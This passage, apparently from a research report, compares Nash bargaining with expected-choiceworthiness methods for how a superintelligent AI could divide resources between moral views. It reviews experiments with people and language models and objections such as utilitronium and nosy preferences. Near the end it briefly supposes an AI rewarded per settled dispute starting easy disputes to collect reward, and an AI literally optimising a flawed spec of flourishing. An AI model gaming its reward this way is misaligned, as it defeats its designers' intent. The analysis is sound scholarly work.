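Harsanyi's theorem limits how far any of these methods can depart from a weighted sum. If the AI and each view rank lotteries by expected utility, and the AI is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every view is, then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of the views' utilities, plus a constant.

When there are two views, the second assumption means that the AI's rating of an option can depend only on the option's position on the graph of the two views' utilities. A fifty-fifty lottery between two options is halfway between them on the graph, and the first assumption means that the AI's rating of the lottery must also be halfway between its ratings of the two options. Because this holds for every pair of options, the rating changes at a constant rate with each view's utility, which makes it a weighted sum.

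The theorem doesn't apply to Nash bargaining, which breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If an agent finds two options equally good, the axiom requires it to find any lottery between them equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that Nash's rule violates this. A universe of pure utilitronium and one of pure human flourishing both have a Nash product of zero, but a coin toss between them has a product of 0.25, so the rule ranks the toss above either universe.

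An AI that bargained afresh at every moment could therefore never act on the result. Suppose the coin lands on utilitronium. Carrying that out has a product of zero and tossing again has a product of 0.25, so the AI keeps tossing for as long as it consults the rule. A sure split is safer, but only if the AI keeps track of what each side has already received. If it turns half the universe into utilitronium and then bargains over the rest without counting that half, the plural view ends up with a quarter of the universe, rather than the whole remaining half.

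The AI could instead bargain once and then permanently follow a weighted sum, with weights chosen to rank the agreed plan highest. It would then behave as coherently as any other maximiser. For the logarithmic view, it would weight the plural utility about 12 per cent more than the hedonist utility on the 0-to-1 scale, which would give that view the same 8 per cent it gets under Nash bargaining. For two linear views, the weights that fit an even split make every other division equally good, including pure utilitronium, so the AI would have no reason to prefer the split or to abandon it.

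The AI could also judge each final outcome by the product of the two utilities in it, the method that earlier favoured a real split over a coin toss. That would make it coherent, but it would choose the option worth 0.4 to each view over the toss worth 0.5 to each, even though both views prefer the toss. Bostrom's formula has the same feature. By Harsanyi's theorem, a coherent AI that defers to linear views whenever they agree can't strictly prefer a mixture of two pure uses to both of the pure uses. To choose a compromise, it needs a hybrid option, a view with diminishing returns, or its own preference for mixtures.

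Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat the violation of independence as an objection in itself, since any method that really differs from MEC must break some axiom of expected utility. Kaczmarek and colleagues reduce the practical problem by proposing that the parties bargain over all the plans the agent can decide on now. A person can't decide now on a plan for the rest of their life, but Jenny can easily decide on a plan that covers both the killing and the donation. A superintelligent AI could decide on far larger plans, so under the same principle the parties would settle much more in a single bargain.

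### The verdict on MEC and Nash bargaining

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared Nash bargaining mainly with a scaled version of MEC, which also has no true common scale. They found the two about equally good at ignoring options that nobody should choose. Nash bargaining was somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, but they weren't sure that this was an advantage. Its indifference to gambles and its dependence on how decisions are grouped both counted in favour of MEC. They tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, and thought that fanaticism was the most plausible reason to disagree.

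The version they published in 2024 is more balanced. They conclude, in a passage that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, that bargaining is neither "obviously superior" nor "clearly inferior" to MEC. Plant had tentatively favored bargaining, mostly because it gives more intuitive answers about charity and very demanding theories.

Of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's two points in favour of MEC, the dependence on grouping matters less for an AI that is dividing the universe than for a person, because the AI can settle far more in a single bargain. The indifference to gambles matters more, because the AI may toss the coin only once.

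## Tests with people and with AI systems

When researchers asked Americans to choose the best compromise between three groups, most preferred the option with the highest Nash product to the one with the highest sum. Tests of AI systems have given less consistent results, and one scheme for combining moral theories almost never chose an obvious compromise. These tests involved clinic bills, trolley problems and charity budgets.

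### How people judge a compromise

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine asked participants to imagine that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals. The proposals differed in how much they would benefit each of three equally large groups, through cheaper medical visits, shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another cut it by $51 for all three. The uneven proposal has the higher sum of benefits (203 against 153), but the even one has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

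Each condition produced 216 answers to scenarios where the two rules disagreed. Among people who saw only the numbers, 54 per cent of answers favoured the proposal with the highest product and 17 per cent the one with the highest sum. Other people also saw charts. One chart showed each proposal as a box whose volume was the product, and another showed bars whose total area was the sum. Among people who saw charts, 67 to 76 per cent of answers favoured the highest product and 11 to 18 per cent the highest sum. Even people whose only chart was the bars favoured the highest product more often, although the bars make the proposal with the highest sum look biggest.

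The answers given without charts are weak evidence. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42 per cent of those answers matched it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. With charts, the figure was 64 to 76 per cent.

The experiment also treats every dollar saved as equally valuable, though a group's first $51 may matter more than its next $50. If the value of a saving grows with its square root, total utility is also higher when everyone saves $51, at 21.4 compared with 21.1. Choices like these therefore can't show whether people multiply utilities or add utilities that grow more slowly as savings increase. The same doubt applied to James's wish to split his budget.

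Participants never had the option of a lottery either. A random draw among three uneven proposals, each leaving out a different group, would give every group an expected saving of about $68. Nash bargaining between groups that value money linearly would therefore select the draw over a certain $51 each. Many of the people who chose $51 for everyone might refuse the draw. If so, they want something that the Nash product doesn't capture, and the same preference makes a coin toss for the universe seem unfair.

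The choice of rule may not matter much for everyday decisions. Moore, Choi and Levine applied both rules to three existing data sets and found that the rules gave different answers in only 0.7 to 1.5 per cent of cases, although this figure depends heavily on how one turns each case into numbers.

### Language models as judges

*Intuitions of Compromise* put the same questions to a 2023 version of GPT-4. It too favoured the product when the rules disagreed. But when the rules agreed, in the scenarios with the simplest numbers, it did no better than chance in three of the four conditions, so its apparent preference for the product is hard to interpret. Smaller models were closer to chance throughout.

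*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared four somewhat later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with people who had divided indivisible goods in an earlier study. The models tended to put efficiency ahead of fairness, and GPT-4o's answers were closest to the human ones. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. They do show that a stated rule is better than relying on a model's own judgment of what is fair.

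### Moral theories that vote in a grid world

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Each agent moves on a small grid where a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. Utilitarianism counts all harm, while deontology counts only harm the agent causes. One of two voting schemes combines the two theories to choose the agent's actions.

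One scheme, Nash voting, is named after Nash's work on equilibrium rather than his work on bargaining. The program gives each theory an equal budget of votes and learns how to spend it to that theory's advantage. The action with the highest credence-weighted total wins. Under the other scheme, variance voting, the program sets the votes directly from how much each theory values each action. It rescales these values to have equal variance and adds them up, weighted by credence.

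A trolley problem with three options tests whether the schemes can compromise. The values below assume that ten people are on the main track:

| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Switch the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

Nash voting almost never chose switching, although it looks like an easy compromise. On a scale from each theory's worst option to its best, switching scores 89 per cent for utilitarianism and 75 per cent for deontology. But under Nash voting, the theory with slightly more credence could win by putting its whole voting budget on its top-ranked option. Variance voting chose switching when the credences were fairly close, and Nash bargaining would choose it at equal credence if the disagreement point were each theory's worst option.

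Nash voting sometimes led to compromise when each theory's delegate had trained against opponents whose aims varied at random. This somewhat supports Newberry and Ord's idea that delegates bargain better if they don't know everything about the vote.

In a simpler problem with two options, the number of people on the track also made no difference to Nash voting. Each theory used its whole budget of votes whether one life or many were at stake, because there was no later decision to save votes for. When the same budget had to cover a second trolley problem, the theories saved some votes if the first problem was minor. If an AI divided the universe only once, there would again be no later decision to save votes for.

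A different weakness of variance voting is that adding an option every theory rejects can change the decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added such an option, a "doomsday" action worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. This increased the variance of the utilitarian values much more than that of the deontological values, so the rescaling shrank the utilitarian vote. In many cases the agent then did nothing instead of switching the trolley. Abdullah's rat proposal distorted his decision in a similar way. Deleting options that every theory rejects solves the problem here, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this to more complicated cases.

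They also mention a danger they didn't investigate. Under Nash voting, a theory might create high-stakes situations for its rivals to make them use up their votes, which would be much like a threat.

### Parliaments built from language models

A proposed automated parliament has AI delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, each consisting of three models: a generator, a modifier and an evaluator. A generator answers a moral question in a way that suits its theory, and the other delegates' modifiers take turns editing the answer to suit theirs. Each evaluator then scores every edited answer from 0 to 1 for its theory, and the answer with the highest credence-weighted total wins.

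Under the proposal, the delegates will believe that the vote uses proportional chances, but the last step is a weighted sum. Any compromise therefore has to come from the editing. If two views are both linear, an editor would have to find a hybrid good to reach a compromise between them.

The designers tested only the evaluators and left the rest for later work: the generators, the modifiers and the training that would teach them to compromise. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers that people had scored for each theory, then asked the models to score 20 more. The typical error was 0.22 to 0.25, compared with 0.28 to 0.45 when the models gave each answer a single moral score and saw no examples. The comparison is unfair because even a perfect judge couldn't match three different targets with one score. The examples alone might also explain much of the improvement.

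Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built a complete system, though it uses MEC instead of a parliament. They trained a separate small model on each of the same three theories and gave the theories equal credence. On everyday moral questions, the combined system agreed with common-sense answers 82 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 77 per cent for the separate models. Combining theories works well when they mostly agree and the models make different mistakes. But the test included no moral dilemmas, where the theories would disagree.

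A delegate's position may also depend on which model represents its theory. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) pooled the moral judgments of several models and found that Llama models had trouble reaching a consistent consensus about deontology and utilitarianism.

### Bargaining on behalf of groups

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) tested negotiation more directly. One language model played the representatives of three groups, and each representative pursued only its own group's interests. In every game, one representative asked for a plan, a second decided which plan to propose, and then everyone voted. When approval had to be unanimous, a single "no" vote gave every group a fallback payoff, which was the disagreement point.

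In 12 games with GPT-4.1, each played under two message conditions, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all of them at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. The veto protected the minority but left the groups with their fallback payoffs in 22 of 24 cases. Nash bargaining assumes that the parties always find an efficient deal, so the disagreement point affects only the terms. If an AI's delegates negotiated as badly as these did, they would usually end up at the disagreement point.

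In a later set of 60 games with Qwen3-Next-80B, two of the four possible plans benefited every group, and the representative at risk of a loss always asked for one of them. The proposer still secured a mutually beneficial agreement in only 6 games, though picking plans at random would have proposed one half the time. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31, about the level of random choice. The voters were more reliable. They accepted all 37 offers that helped everyone, and on each of the 83 offers that would have cost a group points, that group's representative voted no.

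Having one model play every part may make cooperation look easier than it is. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested pairs of models on 1,535 scenarios based on game theory. Models that did better when paired with a copy of themselves lost more when paired with other models. Value systems represented by different companies' models might therefore get worse deals than these experiments suggest, and the most cooperative delegates could lose the most.

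Discussion can also change moral judgments before any bargaining starts. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models rated how acceptable someone's decision was, both alone and after discussing it in a group, and were more utilitarian in groups. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), two models debated a verdict for up to four rounds, and the debate's format influenced their judgment. An AI parliament could therefore drift towards or away from the hedonist view even if each view kept the same number of seats.

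### Dividing a charity budget

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, built the *Moral Parliament Tool*, which lets users fill a parliament with worldviews and choose how it decides. The tool includes 19 hypothetical charitable projects. In one demonstration, Rethink Priorities based the parliament on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Various kinds of utilitarian held about two-thirds of the seats, and the parliament chose among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

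Under MEC, the money went to shrimp welfare and AI. Approval voting spread it more widely. Nash bargaining spread it more widely still, and the result was almost the same as when each worldview spent its own share.

Most of this variety seems to come from the starting shares rather than the bargaining, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that bargaining leads to compromise. In Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, if the delegates reach no deal, each worldview spends a share of the budget proportional to its credence, and they find a better deal only "somewhat rarely".

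The tool also assumes by default that a project's value grows with the square root of its funding. Even "my favourite theory" therefore spreads the budget over several projects, though two of the tool's voting methods consider only single projects. MEC's weighted sum would also divide the universe under this assumption. With equal weights, the hedonist and plural views would get half each if a = b, but the plural view would get one part in 14,401, or about seven million galaxies, if a = 120 and b = 1. So MEC can concentrate nearly everything on one project even when returns diminish.

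Rethink Priorities expects few compromises between worldviews that focus on animals, living people and future generations, because each cares most about a group that matters much less to the others. Its rule of thumb is that a compromise project must be at least half as good as each side's favourite, roughly the same threshold as for hybrid goods. It thinks wagers on how the world will turn out might be among the most common deals in a real moral negotiation, but the tool can't model bargains that extend over time.

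The results also depend on what the user assumes about each project. A tenfold increase in the assumed scale of a project to raise awareness of existential threats made both MEC and Nash bargaining favour it, though approval voting still didn't. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* explains that a later version for bioethics avoids this problem by assuming that all projects have about the same scale. That helps to isolate moral disagreements, but it removes the differences in stakes that make utilitronium a hard case.

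### Harder cases

None of these tests includes an option as extreme as utilitronium. Someone who prefers $51 for every group might be horrified by a universe that is 99 per cent utilitronium, or might accept it if the remaining 1 per cent gave them everything they wanted. Researchers could describe the running example to people and ask them to choose between an even split, a small reserve and a coin toss. Few people can have stable intuitions about a hundred billion galaxies, but the answers would at least show whether people distinguish the split from the toss.

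The delegates were also much less capable than a superintelligent AI's delegates would be. Those in the grid world learned to vote tactically, but they couldn't question the rules or plan outside them. Ali's voters accepted every offer that helped their group, but a shrewder delegate might reject a good offer to get a better one. Researchers could test whether current models bargain this way, or whether they work out a concealed voting rule. If current models see through a procedure, it is unsafe for more capable ones, but their failure to see through it wouldn't show that it is safe.

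Most of the tests also offered some way for both sides to do well. Switching the trolley achieved most of what each theory values, and half of the plans in the Qwen games benefited every group. Two linear views that favor entirely different universes have no such option. The closest test is Ecoffet and Lehman's trolley problem with only two actions, where Nash voting always chose the action favored by the theory with more credence.

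## Objections to compromising with value systems that may be wrong

Bargaining gives a value system resources because people hold it or find it credible, whether or not it is correct. If the hedonist view is correct and gets 10 per cent of the universe, the future will have only about a tenth of the value it could have had. The future will have no value, however, if everything becomes utilitronium and the plural view is correct.

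### What a compromise costs if one view is correct

This objection assumes that one view is correct, that this view is linear in resources, and that resources given to its rivals are worth almost nothing on the correct view. If so, giving the correct view a tenth of the resources produces about a tenth of the attainable value. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* points out that on linear views with no upper limit to value, even a mostly great future needs almost all the available resources.

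*No easy eutopia* uses a measure of value on which a hedonist should consider a universe with 10 per cent utilitronium no better than a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance that humanity soon dies out. But *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future as barren or hollow just because it achieves a tiny fraction of the best feasible value. A hedonist would still think ten billion galaxies of bliss wonderful, though there could have been a hundred billion.

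An AI that doesn't know which view is correct has to weigh this loss against the opposite mistake. Suppose it has credence p in the hedonist view and 1 − p in the plural view, both views are linear, and equally much is at stake on each. If it divides the universe in proportion to credence, the expected fraction of the attainable value is

p² + (1 − p)².

| Credence in the hedonist view | Expected value if the likelier view gets everything | Expected value of the split |
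|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.40 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |

The expected loss from the split is never more than an eighth of the attainable value, and the split removes the risk of getting nothing. Someone who is cautious about moral mistakes might think that loss is worth accepting.

The split loses much more expected value if the stakes differ. If utilitronium is 120 times as valuable on the hedonist view as human flourishing is on the plural view, and hedonism has a credence of 10 per cent, the split achieves only a sixth of the expected value of pure utilitronium. But if the plural view needs only a hundredth of the universe, a future with 99 per cent utilitronium achieves at least 99 per cent of the attainable value whichever view is correct. The objection is therefore serious mainly when value is linear in resources on both views, and most serious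 when one view also has much more at stake.

It also matters whether there are moral facts. Forethought argues that if there are, the correct view would probably strike most people as very weird, even alien. Some people might avoid learning it, and others might accept it without changing what they do, so it could have very little weight in the bargain. If there are no moral facts, no view is correct for everybody, and the objection amounts to a complaint that each side gets less than it wants, which is true of any compromise. But someone who rejects moral facts can still worry that they would become a hedonist after long reflection and regret having settled for a tenth.

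### The case for utilitronium and the case against it

Hedonists can start from the experience of pleasure, which people know feels good without needing a theory. If one blissful experience is good, a second one in another mind should be just as good, since that mind enjoys it equally. On this view, friendship and knowledge matter because of how they make people feel. Humans need variety because they get bored, but a mind that can't get bored loses nothing through repetition. Keeping a galaxy for forests and cities instead of turning it into utilitronium would therefore forgo an enormous amount of bliss. Hedonists can also argue that utilitronium repels people because they struggle to imagine pleasures they have never felt or to care in proportion to very large numbers.

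Pluralists think pleasure is one good among several, and that giving up all the others to get more of it would be a terrible trade. Few parents would choose permanent bliss for a child who would then never know anything, love anyone or remember yesterday. On this view, according to *No easy eutopia*, a future of "happiness machines" without autonomy or growth could lose almost everything of value. Pluralists may also think that a trillion copies of one experience are worth much less than a trillion different lives. And they can doubt that friendship matters only for how it feels, because most people would not want to swap a real friend for a perfect imitation, even one they could never detect.

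Each side can explain away the other's intuitions, so the intuitions don't settle much. Pluralists also argue that making everything into utilitronium would kill people who never agreed to it. This is a strong reason to spare them, but sparing them needs only a small reserve, so the argument leaves open what to do with the other galaxies.

A better argument for caution is that people in a varied universe could later decide to build utilitronium, whereas minds without memory or language couldn't decide to build anything else. Hedonists would lose some bliss by waiting, but it may be a small fraction of the total if the delay is short. However, this argument supports waiting, and permanently splitting the universe between value systems would also give up the option to change course later.

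### Why the supporters of a correct view might settle for a share

Wei Dai and Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed about this in a 2021 online discussion that Dai started. Dai worried that researchers expect people to examine their moral beliefs carefully once AI can help them, although most people don't treat morality that way. Dai quoted Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, which argues that people compete for status by displaying virtue and then experience the competition's rules as moral facts. An AI that faithfully served such people might waste most of the universe or fill parts of it with suffering. Part of Dai found many futures with aligned AI more frightening than one in which a paperclip maximiser wipes out life.

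Kosoy replied that a reasonable way of combining people's values should do at least as well as giving each person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wants. Dai guessed that private utopias would be about midway between paperclips and the best future on a logarithmic scale. If paperclips were worth 1 and the best future 10^40, private utopias would be worth 10^20, which is such a small fraction of the best future that a utilitarian would be nearly as disappointed by them as by paperclips.

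Dai's estimate seems to assume that nobody makes good use of the galaxies the private utopias leave over. Under Nash bargaining, those galaxies would go to people with linear values, including any hedonists.

Kosoy's main answer was that disappointing a utilitarian is no worse in itself than disappointing a paperclip maximiser, since hardly anyone is a utilitarian. A utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill Kosoy and everyone Kosoy loves, because other arrangements of their atoms would produce more pleasure. Kosoy would prefer that outcome to paperclips but would actively oppose anyone trying to build such an AI when something better was possible. For Kosoy, an acceptable compromise must be far better than paperclips and leave nobody with good reason to start an AI race or a war to improve on it.

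Hedonists have a reason to compromise even if they are right, because being right wouldn't help them win a war. If they would win a struggle for the whole universe less than 10 per cent of the time, a guaranteed tenth of it is better than fighting, by their own view that value is proportional to resources. This argument fails if they control the only superintelligent AI. They would then have a reason to compromise only if they cared about other people's consent for its own sake.

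Dai isn't a utilitarian either, but gives significant credence to something close to utilitarianism and wants the future to turn out well by whatever values careful thought would support. Dai would therefore rather solve metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works, and build AI that helps people reflect. Kosoy answered that if most people turned out to be utilitarians, a bargain among them would produce a universe that utilitarians like. But perhaps only a few people would become utilitarians, or most would have if AI hadn't interfered with their thinking. People might also ask an AI to make them more moral, meaning partly that it should remove their doubts.

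Another participant was more hopeful, and thought people might begin with private utopias and gradually move to utilitronium. An AI could let them feel a little of what utilitronium would be like, which might make it less frightening. This participant believes that well-being is objective and measurable, and that people are no more continuous with their own future selves than with anyone else's. If both claims are true, utilitronium is the best outcome even for someone entirely selfish. The claim about future selves is the hardest to accept, and without it a selfish person has little reason to want bliss that other minds will feel.

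Forethought suggests mostly acting as if humans, aliens and AIs would often reach the same moral view under good conditions, because people's efforts would then make more difference to how valuable the future is. That is a reason to protect moral inquiry before permanently dividing everything. However, *Wei Dai's Shortform* warns that solving metaphilosophy may take at least several decades, so the inquiry might not finish before someone has to decide what a superintelligent AI should do.

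### Preferences about how other people live

Bargaining can also reward people for wanting to control or harm others. A utility function can contain any preference, even one about a neighbour's private life. If the neighbour carries on as before, Nash bargaining counts this as a loss to the person who disapproves and compensates them for it, so they get more resources than someone who has no preferences about how others live.

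Suppose Ruth and Karl have equal weight and divide one unit of resources. Both value resources linearly and get nothing without a deal. Karl also loses 0.2 if Ruth has relationships he disapproves of, while Ruth would lose 0.5 by giving them up. Under Nash bargaining, Ruth keeps her relationships but gets only 40 per cent of the resources, while Karl gets 60 per cent. Without his disapproval they would have split the resources equally, so Ruth in effect gives Karl a tenth of the total in exchange for permission to live as she likes. Karl hasn't threatened anyone, so a ban on extortion wouldn't help her.

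Hatred can have a worse effect when many people share it. Dai asked what would happen if a large group wanted to simulate a particular person to punish them, and hardly anyone else objected. Suppose the person's suffering would increase the gain of each of a million people, measured relative to death, by 0.001 per cent. With equal weights, these increases would together multiply the Nash product by about 22,000. The rule would therefore accept the punishment as long as the victim kept more than about 1/22,000 of what they would otherwise have gained.

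Kosoy conceded that under Nash bargaining, infamous people might get an outcome better than death but worse than a private utopia. She thought the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would treat them better, since it roughly maximises the smallest gain. Under that rule, a million small pleasures can't outweigh one person's misery. But Karl would still get extra resources, because the rule would still count his disapproval as a loss.

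### Kosoy's two rounds of bargaining

Kosoy then proposed a different procedure, in which the parties, called users, are all the people alive when the AI is launched. Each user's utility depends on their own experiences e, the other users' experiences e′, and r, which covers everything else they care about but nobody can observe directly. An operator, meaning a rule that turns one function into another, changes each utility function u to

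Du(e, r) = max over e′ of u(e, e′, r).

The new function rates every outcome as if the other users' experiences were exactly what this user would like, so those experiences no longer affect the ranking. Kosoy calls this "denosing", after the term "nosy preferences".

The AI first works out a bargain using these changed functions, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. It then uses the original functions to calculate how good the result would be for each user. Those values become the disagreement point for a second bargain, in which all the original preferences count.

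In the example, the operator removes Karl's disapproval, so the first bargain splits the resources equally and Ruth keeps her relationships. On the original functions, this is worth 0.5 to Ruth and 0.3 to Karl. No other deal improves on it for both of them, so it stands. The result is different if Ruth would lose only 0.1 by giving up the relationships:

| Ruth's loss if she gives up the relationships | Nash bargaining alone | Kosoy's procedure |
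|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | She keeps them. Ruth gets 40%, Karl 60% | She keeps them. Ruth gets 50%, Karl 50% |
| 0.1 | She gives them up. Ruth gets 55%, Karl 45% | She gives them up. Ruth gets 65%, Karl 35% |

In the second row, Ruth agrees to change under either method, but Karl has to give her more in return under Kosoy's. The procedure allows people to care about how others live, but they have to give something in return for any change they want.

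Kosoy defended this approach with the example of a majority who are disgusted by gay sex and don't want it to happen anywhere. Kosoy would rather tolerate distant things that seem wrong than let other people control Kosoy's own life. Many people would agree, but this is a moral principle, and the operator applies it before any bargaining begins, so someone who thinks a community should share one way of life can't bargain over it on equal terms.

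### What the operator removes

The operator treats disapproval and compassion the same way. Suppose Karl is Ruth's brother, and she has joined a sect that makes its members live in pain, instead of having relationships he dislikes. His loss of 0.2 now comes from grief, but the numbers are the same, so he still has to give up 15 per cent of all the resources to persuade her to leave, three times as much as under Nash bargaining alone. The first bargain gives no weight to a wish to stop someone else's suffering if the sufferer is a user who accepts it.

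Compromising with value systems that may be wrong usually does little harm, since people who are suffering can bargain for themselves. Animals and newly created minds can't, because they aren't users. Dai feared that people would fill their utopias with simulated inferiors to dominate. Kosoy would forbid users to simulate existing people without consent but would let them create new people to dominate. Kosoy admitted that this could be bad, but considered it better than a universe filled with paperclips.

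If the feelings of created minds belong to r, the basic operator keeps other people's concern for those minds, so these people could offer resources in return for better treatment. Forethought expects such trades to improve the welfare of digital minds considerably if doing so takes few resources and a minority cares enough. The offers might fail if the owner enjoys cruelty, or if the people who object have little to give.

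Kosoy also considered a stronger operator that removes r as well, for users whose unusual views would block any agreement, such as people who prefer an empty universe to one containing any suffering. With this operator, these people's preferences in the first bargain would concern only their own experiences. Another participant worried that it might be used on altruists who are trying to prevent terrible suffering. Kosoy was willing to use it on people who would truly stick to such a view, but thought there were few of them.

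The amount of utilitronium could depend on whom the AI applies the operator to. If the AI applied it only to the hedonists in the running example, they would care only about their own pleasure in the first bargain and have no reason to ask for galaxies of other blissful minds. If the AI applied it only to people who need little for themselves but find utilitronium horrifying, their horror would disappear and nearly everything could become utilitronium. Either group could try to undo this in the second bargain, but they would have to give up something else in exchange. The AI can't apply the operator to everyone, because then nobody's preferences would determine what happens outside the users' experiences.

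Some wishes are harder to separate. A user might want to experience an enemy's suffering in every detail, which could require running a copy of the enemy's mind. If the AI counts the copy as part of the user's experience, the operator leaves the wish unchanged and the enemy may be unable to stop it. If the AI counts the copy as another user, the first bargain might give the copy a pleasant life and force the user who hates it to share that life. Kosoy hoped that a better mathematical account of which minds a physical process contains would solve this, but said this was still unclear.

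### Staged conflicts

Another objection is that an AI could carry out a compromise too literally. *Why the AI alignment problem might be unsolvable* considers an AI with four competing utility functions. It argues that optimising all four would amount to optimising for conflict resolution, so the AI would fill the universe with tiny artificial conflicts between artificial agents and settle each one as fast as possible.

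This doesn't follow, because maximising several utility functions differs from maximising the number of disputes settled between them. In the running example, neither view values staged conflicts, so spending a tenth of the universe on them would reduce each view's gains by a tenth and therefore lower the Nash product.

One reply to the objection imagines that each utility function approves or disapproves of every action, and that the AI chooses at random among the actions they all approve of. A single function that disapproved of staged conflicts would be enough to prevent them. The person who had raised the objection accepted the point. (The rule has its own faults, since there may be no action that all the functions approve of, and it is as likely to choose a barely acceptable action as an excellent one.)

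The objection would be stronger against an AI trained to value agreement itself. If designers rewarded a model for each dispute it settled, it could get more reward by starting disputes that were easy to settle. The same person suggested that an AI could also go wrong by pursuing only what all the views had in common. The hedonist and plural views both favour good health today, but a universe full of healthy bodies that feel nothing and do nothing would be worthless under both.

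An AI could also give each view the agreed share and still produce something nobody wants. Suppose its description of human flourishing is slightly wrong, and it looks for the arrangement of matter that meets this description with the fewest resources. It might fill the plural view's half of the universe with short, repetitive scenes that have all the listed features of a good life. A search for hybrid goods could make this worse, because errors in both descriptions might make an option seem excellent on both views.

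Errors of this kind are a risk for any powerful optimiser, but dividing the universe between views limits how much one error can waste. Suppose each view's description has an independent 20 per cent chance of being so wrong that the view's share is wasted. If one view gets everything, the chance of losing everything is 20 per cent. If two views split the universe evenly, that chance falls to 4 per cent, but there is a 32 per cent chance of losing half. The split makes total loss less likely, but the expected loss is still 20 per cent.

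A participant in the discussion with Dai and Kosoy preferred to limit the AI's optimisation until civilisation had worked out more about what it values. Until then, the AI would stay within values that people understand fairly well and avoid strange or controversial outcomes, even if this meant astronomical waste. This would make staged conflicts and false flourishing less likely, but it would also rule out utilitronium for the time being. Hedonists would have to wait while everyone else got something close to what they already wanted.
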